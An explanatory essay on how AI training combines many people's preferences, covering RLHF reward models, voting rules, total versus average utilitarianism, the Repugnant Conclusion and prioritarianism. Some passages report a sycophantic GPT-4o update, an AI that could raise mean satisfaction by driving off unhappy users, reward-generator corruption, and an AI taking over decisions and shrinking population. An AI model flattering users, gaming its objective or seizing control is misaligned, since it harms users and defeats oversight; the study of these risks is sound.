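# Total, average and prioritarian aggregation in AI objectives built from many people's preferences

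## How many people's preferences become one objective

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments. They show people several answers to the same question, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. People disagree, but training needs a single objective, one number to increase, so some procedure has to combine their judgments. Social choice theory and welfare economics study such procedures. Choosing one raises ethical questions, such as whether a large benefit to one person can outweigh small losses to many others, and whose preferences count.

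*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four candidate answers to each prompt they saw, and to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. One of its nearly one thousand test prompts asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion with a positive average rating was to give only the economic advantages, with no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks. Another, also rated positively, was to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. A third was to explain the Islamic context. No answer can satisfy all three. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier account of the same survey, acknowledges disagreements "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

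Hitzig and colleagues still scored each answer, giving it credit for every criterion it met. The credit was the criterion's mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. Under that formula, a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as an equally well-rated criterion that only its own writer rated. With a square root it would count four times as much, and with no root, sixteen times. The ratings give no reason to prefer one of these formulas, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not the only one or necessarily the best. They also made a shorter list of at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal question, the short list kept a mention of gender equality but dropped the ban on moral commentary and the request for Islamic context.

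In a follow-up study, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. Some of that gap is expected, because averaging removes disagreement that remains in individual choices.

### Preference, utility and welfare

Someone who prefers A to B would rather have A, but the preference alone doesn't show how strongly they feel. A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for preferred options. If only the order matters, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences equally well. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a condition under which the gaps between the numbers matter too. If a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function, and the relative sizes of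 the gaps between its numbers reflect which risks the person would take.

The unit and zero point of each person's utility function are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ana's and Ben's utility functions alone therefore can't establish that Ana gains more from an answer than Ben loses. That requires a further judgment, which economists call an interpersonal comparison. Anyone who adds up different people's utilities has made one, knowingly or not.

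Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some economists and philosophers treat the satisfaction of preferences as a good proxy for it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews the standard doubts, which are that people can be misinformed about what they are choosing and can adapt to bad circumstances by no longer wanting what they have no hope of getting. These doubts are the reason for distinguishing revealed preferences, which people show by choosing, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. For example, someone with a weak business plan may prefer praise to accurate criticism, but satisfying that preference may lead them to lose their savings.

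AI research often treats these notions as the same. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They favoured highly cited papers that built on four well-known ones, so the finding describes influential work better than the field as a whole. The substitution can also be tacit, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that it is often made under the names "reward" and "utility". In the training methods below, "reward" means a number fitted to people's expressed preferences, and that number may not track their welfare.

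### Aggregation rules and social welfare functions

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences or utilities into one ranking of options. Voting systems are the familiar case, and they can disagree about identical ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

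| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under one of three voting rules. The Borda rule awards two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here C, and transfers its six ballots to those voters' next choices, after which A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The method discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first.

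All three rules use only rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such a rule must copy the ranking of one fixed person if it always produces a complete and consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks A against B based only on how people rank those two options. One way to avoid this result is to use utilities as well as rankings, but that again requires interpersonal comparisons.

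A social welfare function is an aggregation rule written as a formula that gives each outcome one number computed from individual utilities. (Arrow used the term more broadly, for rules that work from rankings.) A common form is the weighted sum

$$W(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(a),$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the utility of person $i$ under outcome $a$ and $w_i$ is the weight on that person. Setting every weight to 1 gives the total and setting every weight to $1/n$ gives the average, while other formulas give priority to people who are worse off.

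Somebody has to choose the weights, and equal weights are also a choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, apply this point even to a simple classifier trained for accuracy. Its objective has the form of a social welfare function in which everybody has the same weight and each person gets a utility of 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. If one system handles both medical scans and film recommendations, misreading a person's scan counts the same as getting a person's film recommendation wrong.

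### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The best-known method for training a language model on many people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they tune the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

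The people who supply the preferences are called annotators, and many are paid contractors. In a typical task, an annotator compares two answers to one prompt. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer briskly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other starts with sympathy, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. Neither answer is incorrect. Many annotation forms let annotators record how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training. A slight preference for the brisk answer then counts as much as a strong preference for the warm one.

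The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

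Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right)}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator rejected. Suppose the reward model currently puts the warm answer one point above the brisk one. An annotator who chose the warm answer adds about 0.31 to the loss, and one who chose the brisk answer adds about 1.31. The first comparison pushes the scores further apart and the second pulls them together, and training settles where the pushes and pulls from all the comparisons balance.

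The formula has no term for who the annotator was. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared standard. That is reasonable when annotators are trying to spot the same factual error, but when they hold different values, fitting the scores also aggregates their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences.

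In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the classical version the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has drifted from the second. A larger $\beta$ makes drift cheaper. At the theoretical optimum, a gap of $d$ between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\beta d}$. With $\beta=10$, a gap of only half a point multiplies them by about 148. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that aggregation errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the finished chatbot.

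Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, using a loss of the same logistic form.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a chatbot after its initial training on text. According to Lambert, it shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers also use preferences generated by other AI models, though outsiders do not know in what proportions. The problem of combining people's preferences is therefore most direct where the training signal comes from human judgment rather than from a program or another AI model.

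### Reward models and system-level objectives

A reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Companies also judge whole products by system-level objectives that they try to raise, such as total use or mean satisfaction per user. Mean satisfaction averages one figure per user, whereas the logistic loss used to train a reward model has one term per comparison. The annotators who make those comparisons need not be the product's users.

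OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that involved both kinds. The company trained its GPT-4o model on several reward signals with different weights. Before releasing an update, it gave the new version to a small share of users and looked at aggregate figures for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. For an update in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

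Within days OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. The company's early diagnosis was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behaviour in check. This explanation came after the fact and not from a controlled experiment, but the episode is still a clear case in which users' preferences were favourable in aggregate while the company judged the model's behaviour not to be good for them.

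### Fixed and variable populations

So far, the answers have changed but the set of people has been fixed. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's question of whether society should promote total wellbeing, average wellbeing or something else. Climate policy raises this question because it can affect how many people will live. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied the question to AI. Eckersley argued that a system that helps allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money has to make trade-offs between the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people,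 whether or not anyone has written those trade-offs down.

A population is fixed when the same people count under every option, and variable when the choice changes who counts. If a developer uses a thousand annotators' preferences to choose between two answers, the population is fixed. A health programme that affects how many children are born has a variable population. Philosophers rarely discuss another variable case, in which a software update attracts some users and drives others away. This changes who is included in the company's average, even though nobody is born or dies.

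The hidden-assumptions charge is that AI systems built in these ways use a contestable rule for weighing people that their makers have not stated or defended. Applied to population ethics, the charge is that this rule already determines whether the system favours the total, the average or the worse-off, and whose preferences count.

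## Total and average aggregation, and when they differ

The simplest ways to combine utilities are to add them up and to take their mean. Write $n(a)$ for the number of people who count under outcome $a$. Total aggregation ranks outcomes by $T(a)$ and average aggregation ranks them by $A(a)$, where

$$T(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n(a)}u_i(a),\qquad A(a)=\frac{T(a)}{n(a)}.$$

When the utilities measure how well people's lives go, philosophers call the two views total and average utilitarianism.

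Suppose that outcomes $a$ and $b$ contain the same number of people, $n$. Then

$$A(a)-A(b)=\frac{T(a)-T(b)}{n},$$

and because $n$ is positive, the two differences have the same sign. The outcome with the larger total always has the larger average.

The proof assumes only that $a$ and $b$ contain the same number of people, so it holds even if the people are different. It also holds for gambles, because the expected total is $n$ times the expected average. A developer who compares answers using the utilities of the same thousand annotators gets the same ranking whether they add or average those utilities.

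Total and average aggregation can rank outcomes differently when the number of people varies. For example, 100 people at utility 6 have a total of 600 and an average of 6, while 200 people at utility 4 have a total of 800 and an average of 4. Total aggregation therefore ranks the larger population first, while average aggregation ranks the smaller one first.

### The neutral level

Adding the same constant to everybody's utility raises the average by that constant in every outcome, so it doesn't change the ranking by average. The total rises by the constant times the number of people, which is more in a larger population. If someone relabels the scale in the example by subtracting 5 from every utility, the 100 people are at 1 and the 200 are at −1. The totals are then 100 and −200, which reverses the ranking by total. The averages are 1 and −1, in the same order as before.

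The total therefore needs a neutral level, the utility at which including a person makes things neither better nor worse. If that level is $c$ on the original scale, the totals are $100(6-c)$ and $200(4-c)$, which are equal when $c=2$. The larger population ranks first only if the neutral level is below 2.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes a neutral life as one with the same welfare as a life that has nothing good or bad in it. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, would count a life without either as neutral and a life of a few happy days as worth living. Someone who thinks a good life needs friendship or achievement might not count those few happy days as a life worth living. People's choices between chatbot answers don't show which lives are neutral, since the zero of a utility function fitted to choices is arbitrary.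 The average doesn't need a zero, although it still needs interpersonal comparisons.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if we rank populations by total utility, then however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living will rank higher. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with excellent lives, each at utility 100, have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each at utility 1, have a total of two trillion, so they rank higher. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares the larger sum to the mass of milk in a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop.

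Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a harsher version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people live in torment at −100 and three trillion live at 1, the total is still two trillion, twice that of the ten billion excellent lives. Someone might accept the original conclusion but reject this one because they give suffering more weight than happiness.

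In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 researchers state that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they disagree about why. Some think the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable, because nobody can picture trillions of people and readers may imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others point out that such large populations may never be feasible, in which case maximizing the total might lead to sensible choices in every real decision.

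Parfit replied to the point about large numbers that we don't need to picture any particular number to understand the belief that *no* number of such lives would be better. That seems right, but readers may still be imagining the wrong kind of life. If they picture a life at utility 1 as miserable, they are judging a population below the neutral level, and total aggregation ranks that population as bad too.

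### The Sadistic Conclusion

The average avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since an average of 100 is higher than an average of 1. But it gives bad results when people are added to a population that is already doing well. Suppose 100 people have utility 10, and one of two groups will be added without affecting them. Adding 100 people at 5, who all have good lives, lowers the average to 7.5. Adding ten people at −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 8.2. Judged by the average, adding the ten people who suffer is better. Arrhenius gave the name "Sadistic Conclusion" to the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

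A defender can reply that both additions lower the average, so average utilitarianism would favour adding nobody if that were an option. This reply fails in another of Parfit's cases, which Arrhenius recounts, where most people live in a hell run by sadistic tyrants and any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. If 100 people at −10 have 100 children at −9, the average rises to −9.5, so average utilitarianism favours creating 100 more lives of torment.

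Both objections rely on a neutral level, because without one nobody could say that the added lives are bad. Average aggregation doesn't need a neutral level to rank outcomes, but people need one to judge whether those rankings are acceptable.

### Views between and beside the two

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested a compromise, which multiplies average utility by a function of population size that levels off:

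$$f(n)=1+k+k^2+\dots+k^{n-1},\qquad 0<k<1.$$

In small populations $f(n)$ grows almost as fast as $n$, so the rule behaves like the total. In large ones it approaches a ceiling of $1/(1-k)$, so the rule behaves like the average and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius shows that it still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If $k=0.9$ and the population starts with one person at 100, adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, which is higher than the value of about 92 from adding two people at 1.

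The philosopher Theodore Sider instead discounted people by rank. The best-off person counts in full, the next best-off counts $k$ times as much, the next $k^2$, and so on, with a separate ranking for people below zero. This also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can favor inequality. With $k=0.9$, two people with welfare 10 have a combined value of 19. If one rises to 14.8 and the other falls to 5, the value rises to 19.3, although total welfare has fallen and one person has lost half of theirs. Sider himself rejected the rule for this reason.

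Critical-level views, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtract a critical level $c$ from each person's utility before adding. Each person therefore contributes $u_i-c$, where $c$ is usually above the neutral level. With $c=3$, the 100 people at 6 contribute 300 and the 200 people at 4 contribute 200, so the smaller population ranks first. Lives at utility 1 now count as −2 each, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. But the Sadistic Conclusion returns, because adding five terrible lives at −10 counts as −65, which ranks above adding a hundred decent lives at 2, which counts as −100. Parfit adds that a weaker Repugnant Conclusion survives, because enough lives just above $c$ can still outweigh any number of excellent ones. How bad that is depends on how good a life at $c$ is.

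Person-affecting views drop the idea that every happy life adds value. In a simple version, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If the 100 people at 6 and the 200 at 4 are entirely different people, neither outcome is worse for anyone, so neither is worse than the other. As Zuber and colleagues observe, such a view may rank a vast population of barely good lives as no worse than a small population of excellent ones if the people are different. Parfit objected that the same reasoning would apply if everyone in one of the two worlds were suffering. Defenders can answer that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one is not good, but then they have to explain the difference.

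### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

A short argument suggests why every proposal so far has had unacceptable implications. Suppose ten people each have a utility of 100. Adding 9,990 people at 1, without affecting the first ten, does not seem to make things worse. Moving all 10,000 people to 2 then looks like an improvement, since the total rises from 10,990 to 20,000, the average rises from about 1.1 to 2, and the inequality disappears. So 10,000 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100. With larger numbers and smaller utilities, the same two steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

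Many philosophers escape by denying the first step, and say that adding people with very poor lives can make things worse even if those lives are worth living. Arrhenius set out to show that this doesn't help. The theorem of 2000 drops that step and derives a contradiction from six other conditions. The version of 2011 has five, which Arrhenius considers weaker and harder to reject:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
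|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better | None of the rules above |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some number $n$, giving $n$ people very good lives rather than barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off | Maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person |
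| Non-Elitism | Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough much worse-off people up to that person's new level | Sider's discounted sum |
| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of lives at some negative level, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives | The average, Ng's compromise and critical-level views |
| Weak Quality Addition | For some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones | The total |

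The last four conditions also apply when unaffected people exist in the background. This matters for the average because, in a large and happy population, adding a few terrible lives barely lowers the mean, while adding a great many modestly good ones lowers it a lot.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The proof repeats the small trade-offs in Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority until they add up to large ones, which conflict with the remaining conditions. Every rule therefore has at least one unpleasant implication, so finding one is not by itself a reason to change rules. People who choose the total or the average have to say which condition they are willing to give up.

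Parfit tried to avoid the problem by denying that such comparisons are precise. Suppose that life as a fairly successful writer would be no worse for you than life as a doctor, and life as a doctor no worse than life as a slightly more successful writer. The less successful writer's life is still worse than the more successful writer's. "No worse than" is therefore not transitive, so a long series of small steps from excellent lives to barely good ones need not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit could then hold that enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, even though each additional poorer life adds no less value than the one before.

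Arrhenius had doubts about this kind of escape. If we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is unclear why we couldn't compare a population of excellent lives with a population of poor ones. The view is also difficult to use in AI, because a training objective has to give each outcome a number, and Parfit acknowledged that real numbers can't represent the view. A developer who agrees with Parfit therefore couldn't write it down as a social welfare function.

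### An argument from risk

The objections so far appeal to intuitions about strange populations. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, argue against the average from much more ordinary ideas about risk. In their example, a fair coin decides whether Ann will exist:

| Coin | Lottery F | Lottery G |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 9 |
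| Tails | Bob 7, no Ann | Bob 1, no Ann |

Ann's prospects are the same in both lotteries. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 in F, and an even chance of 1 or 9 in G, so G is better for Bob. The expected average is 4 in F and 3 in G, so average aggregation selects F, even though it is worse for Bob and no better for Ann. The expected total is 4.5 in F and 5.5 in G, so total aggregation selects G. Everyone in the example has a positive utility, so the argument doesn't depend on where the zero is.

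The average fails because it lets unaffected people influence a comparison. Suppose a rule ranks one distribution of utility, $u$, above another, $v$, when another group of people exists, but ranks $v$ above $u$ when that group does not exist. Suppose also that a fair coin decides whether the group exists. A plan that delivers $u$ with the group and $v$ without it gives the better result however the coin lands, so it should rank above the reverse plan. But the people who are certain to exist face the same odds under both plans, and the other group is unaffected, so the plans should rank equally. To avoid this contradiction, the ranking of $u$ and $v$ must not depend on whether the group exists.

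Gustafsson and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Their two main premises are that a plan is better if it turns out better in every possible state of the world, and that a plan is better if it improves the odds for people who are sure to exist while leaving everybody else alone. They add some more technical premises, among them that the rule can compare any two certain outcomes, that names don't matter, and that in at least one case adding a person is exactly neutral. Any rule that satisfies all of them ranks plans by

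$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\big(\phi(u_i)-\phi(c)\big)\Big]$$

for some critical level $c$ and some increasing function $\phi$. The plain expected total is the case in which $\phi$ changes nothing and $c$ is zero.

The theorem rules out the average, but it doesn't single out the total. It doesn't fix $c$, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over the neutral level, and it allows a curved $\phi$ that gives priority to people who are worse off. An egalitarian can also reject the verdict about Ann and Bob. They are equal in lottery F whenever both exist, and an egalitarian might think that equality is worth a loss to Bob.

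### Averages in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach a related result by asking how average utilitarianism behaves when most people are unaffected by the choice. Adding 300 unaffected people at utility 0 to each option in the earlier example, 100 people at 6 or 200 at 4, changes the averages to $600/400=1.5$ and $800/500=1.6$, so the larger group ranks first. The options tie when there are exactly 200 unaffected people; the smaller group ranks first below that number and the larger group above it.

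Their first theorem generalises this. When the background population is large enough and has average utility $c$, the average ranks two options in the same way as a critical-level view with critical level $c$, whenever that view ranks one strictly above the other. How large the background must be depends on the options. In this example, the larger group ranks higher if the background average is below 2, and the smaller group ranks higher if it is above 2. The threshold is the same as for the neutral level because, in a large world, the background average plays the same role. Ng's compromise behaves in the same way.

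The average can also lead to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If more than about two trillion people already exist with an average utility of 0, adding two trillion people with utility 1 raises the average more than adding ten billion with utility 100. Zuber and colleagues mention such cases as a reason not to hold the Repugnant Conclusion against the total alone.

Whether this matters in practice depends on who counts as part of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas include people who have died and other animals that can fare well or badly, which makes the background much larger than the present human population. They admit that their argument is harder to make against versions of the average view that average only over the future. A company that averages satisfaction over its current users has no such background, so for its purposes total and average aggregation still differ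 greatly.

### Users who leave

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, 80 with a utility of 7 and 20 with a utility of 2. The mean is 6. The company then redesigns the product in a way that nobody likes. The 80 fall to 6.5 and the other 20 leave. Here is how the change looks on different measures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean among current users | 6 | 6.5 |
| Sum over current users | 600 | 520 |
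| Mean over the original 100, if leavers get 0 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Mean over the original 100, if leavers get 5 elsewhere | 6 | 6.2 |

The company's reported mean rises by half a point. If life without the product is worth 0 to those who left, all 100 people are worse off.

The last row shows why the sum over current users isn't a safe substitute. If the 20 move to a rival and reach 5, they gain 60 in total while the other 80 lose 40, so people are better off overall even though the sum over current users has dropped. The gains and losses cancel out if the leavers reach 4. The company can't tell from its own satisfaction data whether they are above or below 4, because they no longer answer its surveys.

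New users distort the mean in the opposite direction. If 40 people join the 80 satisfied users at 7, and the new users are at 5 but would have been at 3 without the product, 40 people gain and nobody loses. The mean still falls from 7 to about 6.3, so a team with a target for mean satisfaction has a reason to discourage these people from joining.

Adding up ratings creates a different problem, because on a scale from 1 to 10 every user adds at least one point to the sum, even someone who hates the product and uses it only because their employer insists. The scale in effect puts the neutral level below the worst possible rating. Six hundred users who each give a 1 then produce a higher total than 80 users who each give a 7 (600 against 560). This resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, except that here the larger group's experiences may not be worth having at all.

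The 20 people who stopped using the product still exist, and their lives go better or worse depending on what the company does. Each of them has a utility under both designs, even if nobody measures it. Once the company counts all 100 people both before and after, the population is fixed, and the total and the average rank the designs the same way again. The company lacks information about the former users' utilities, and could get some of it by surveying a sample of them. But no survey could supply a utility for a person who never exists. When a choice affects how many people are born, the neutral level is unavoidable unless the rule is an average, which has its own problems.

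### AI systems that could change the population

An AI system that acts on a mean has more ways to raise it than one that only reports it. In the chatbot example, getting rid of the 20 dissatisfied users would raise the mean from 6 to 7 without making anyone better off. A system that searches for ways to raise the mean could find that strategy, and so could a system with much more power over people than a chatbot has.

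The agent described in Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) learns human values statistically from people, so it could try to improve its score by altering those people. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, and proposes to prevent it with a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. For an average, that means fixing the set of people whose valuations count, for instance as everyone alive when the agent starts work. The agent then can't improve its score by making future people easier to please, because it uses the values that people had at the start. It also can't improve its score by removing dissatisfied people, because their presumably unfavourable views of a future in which they have been removed stay in the average.

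Because the set is fixed, the total and the average are equivalent again, so the design also avoids the choice between them. However, people born later count only indirectly, as far as the people in the set care about them. Hibbard discusses how an AI system might adapt as humanity's values evolve, but every time the system updates the set, the question of who belongs in it comes up again.

Economists who model advanced AI face the choice between the total and the average explicitly. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a transformative AI, by which they mean one that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and ask what it might maximise after taking over major decisions. In their Benthamite case, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, it maximises total welfare. In their Millian case, named after John Stuart Mill, it maximises the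 average at each moment. They fit both into a single formula with two parameters:

$$\int_0^\infty N(t)^{\nu}\,e^{-\rho t}\,u\!\left(\Big[\sum_{i} c_i(t)^{\mu}\Big]^{1/\mu}\right)M(t)\,dt.$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of people at time $t$, $c_i(t)$ is what person $i$ consumes, $\rho$ is the rate at which the future is discounted, and $M(t)$ is the probability that humanity has survived to time $t$. Aversion to inequality is controlled by $\mu$. At $\mu=1$ there is no aversion, and lower values give more weight to people who consume less. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how much population size matters. With $\mu=1$, setting $\nu=1$ gives the Benthamite case and $\nu=0$ gives the Millian one.

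Values of $\nu$ between 0 and 1 are compromises between average and total aggregation. If we multiply average utility by $N^{\nu}$ in the example of 100 people at 6 and 200 at 4, the two populations tie when $2^{\nu}=1.5$, or $\nu$ is about 0.58. The larger population ranks first when $\nu$ is above that value, and the smaller one ranks first when it is below. It is hard to imagine what evidence a developer could use to choose between 0.5 and 0.65.

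Growiec and Prettner argue that the differences would be vast if the AI were powerful enough to control population size. They associate the Benthamite case with the Repugnant Conclusion. In the Millian case, they expect a preference for a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

Their formula doesn't quite support the second warning. It applies $u$ to everyone's total consumption, so with $\nu=0$ and $\mu=1$ population size drops out, and the AI would gain nothing by having fewer people. The warning does follow if $u$ applies to consumption per person, because machines do all the work in their model and fewer people would share the same output.

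The per-person version also makes the effect of maximizing total utility clearer. Suppose 100 units of consumption are shared equally, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of what they get, so that one unit gives a utility of zero. Average utility is highest with a single person who consumes everything. Total utility is highest with 37 people, who each get about 2.7 units and have a utility of roughly 1. If output grows tenfold, total utility is highest with 368 people, who still get about 2.7 units each. Their lives are some way above the neutral level, so this is milder than Parfit's example, but all of the growth has gone into adding people rather than improving lives. A different utility curve or zero point would change the figures.

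Growiec and Prettner's baseline, in which a well-aligned AI looks after humanity with no risk of extinction, has the same form as their Millian case and no term for population size. They say that nobody knows the true form of the welfare function. They also warn that an AI devoted to human well-being could still use parameters that many people would reject.

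## Priority for the worse-off

Neither total nor average aggregation depends on how utility is spread among people. Suppose a developer is choosing between two behaviours for a chatbot with three users. Option X gives them utilities of 9, 5 and 1, and option Y gives them 5, 5 and 4. The sum is 15 under X and 14 under Y, so X ranks higher under both total and average aggregation.

Someone might still choose Y over X. The first user would lose four points and the third would gain only three, but the third has much less to begin with. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) generalized this idea as the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

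### The Priority View as a formula

Parfit starts from a case by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city where the disabled child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Utilitarians also help badly off people first when those people are easier to help, but the Priority View gives them extra weight even when they are harder to help.

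Economists and philosophers usually write prioritarian aggregation as

$$P(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(u_i(a)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is concave, meaning that it keeps rising but flattens out. The square root is a simple example. Under X the square roots add up to $3+2.24+1=6.24$, and under Y to $2.24+2.24+2=6.47$ (allowing for rounding), so Y ranks first. Raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum, while raising someone from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16.

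Prioritarian weighting applies to utility, not money. An extra $100 usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, but utilitarians accept this too, and a good measure of utility already reflects it. Parfit therefore assumes that a unit of utility is an equally large benefit whoever receives it, and adds the moral claim that equal benefits matter less when they go to better-off people.

Prioritarianism leaves open how much less a benefit counts when it goes to someone better off. In figures that Parfit gives for a choice like Nagel's, the children are at 20 and 10 in the city, or at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The sum of square roots is higher in the suburb (8 against 7.63), so a prioritarian can disagree with Nagel. A steeper curve such as $-1/u$ narrowly favours the city. Parfit says we simply have to use our judgement about how large a benefit to better-off people would outweigh a benefit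 to someone worse off.

### Equality, the minimum and the product

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and prioritarians do not. Parfit illustrates the difference with altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On the Priority View, a benefit to the third user matters a great deal because that user is at 1, and it would matter just as much if the other two were also at 1.

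The views disagree about what happens if we cut the two 5s in option Y to 4. Nobody gains, but the inequality disappears. Egalitarians who object to inequality as such have to say that the change is an improvement in one respect, even if they think it makes things worse overall. Parfit calls the objection to this implication the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians can say that the change is in no way good, and so can egalitarians who object only to unjust treatment.

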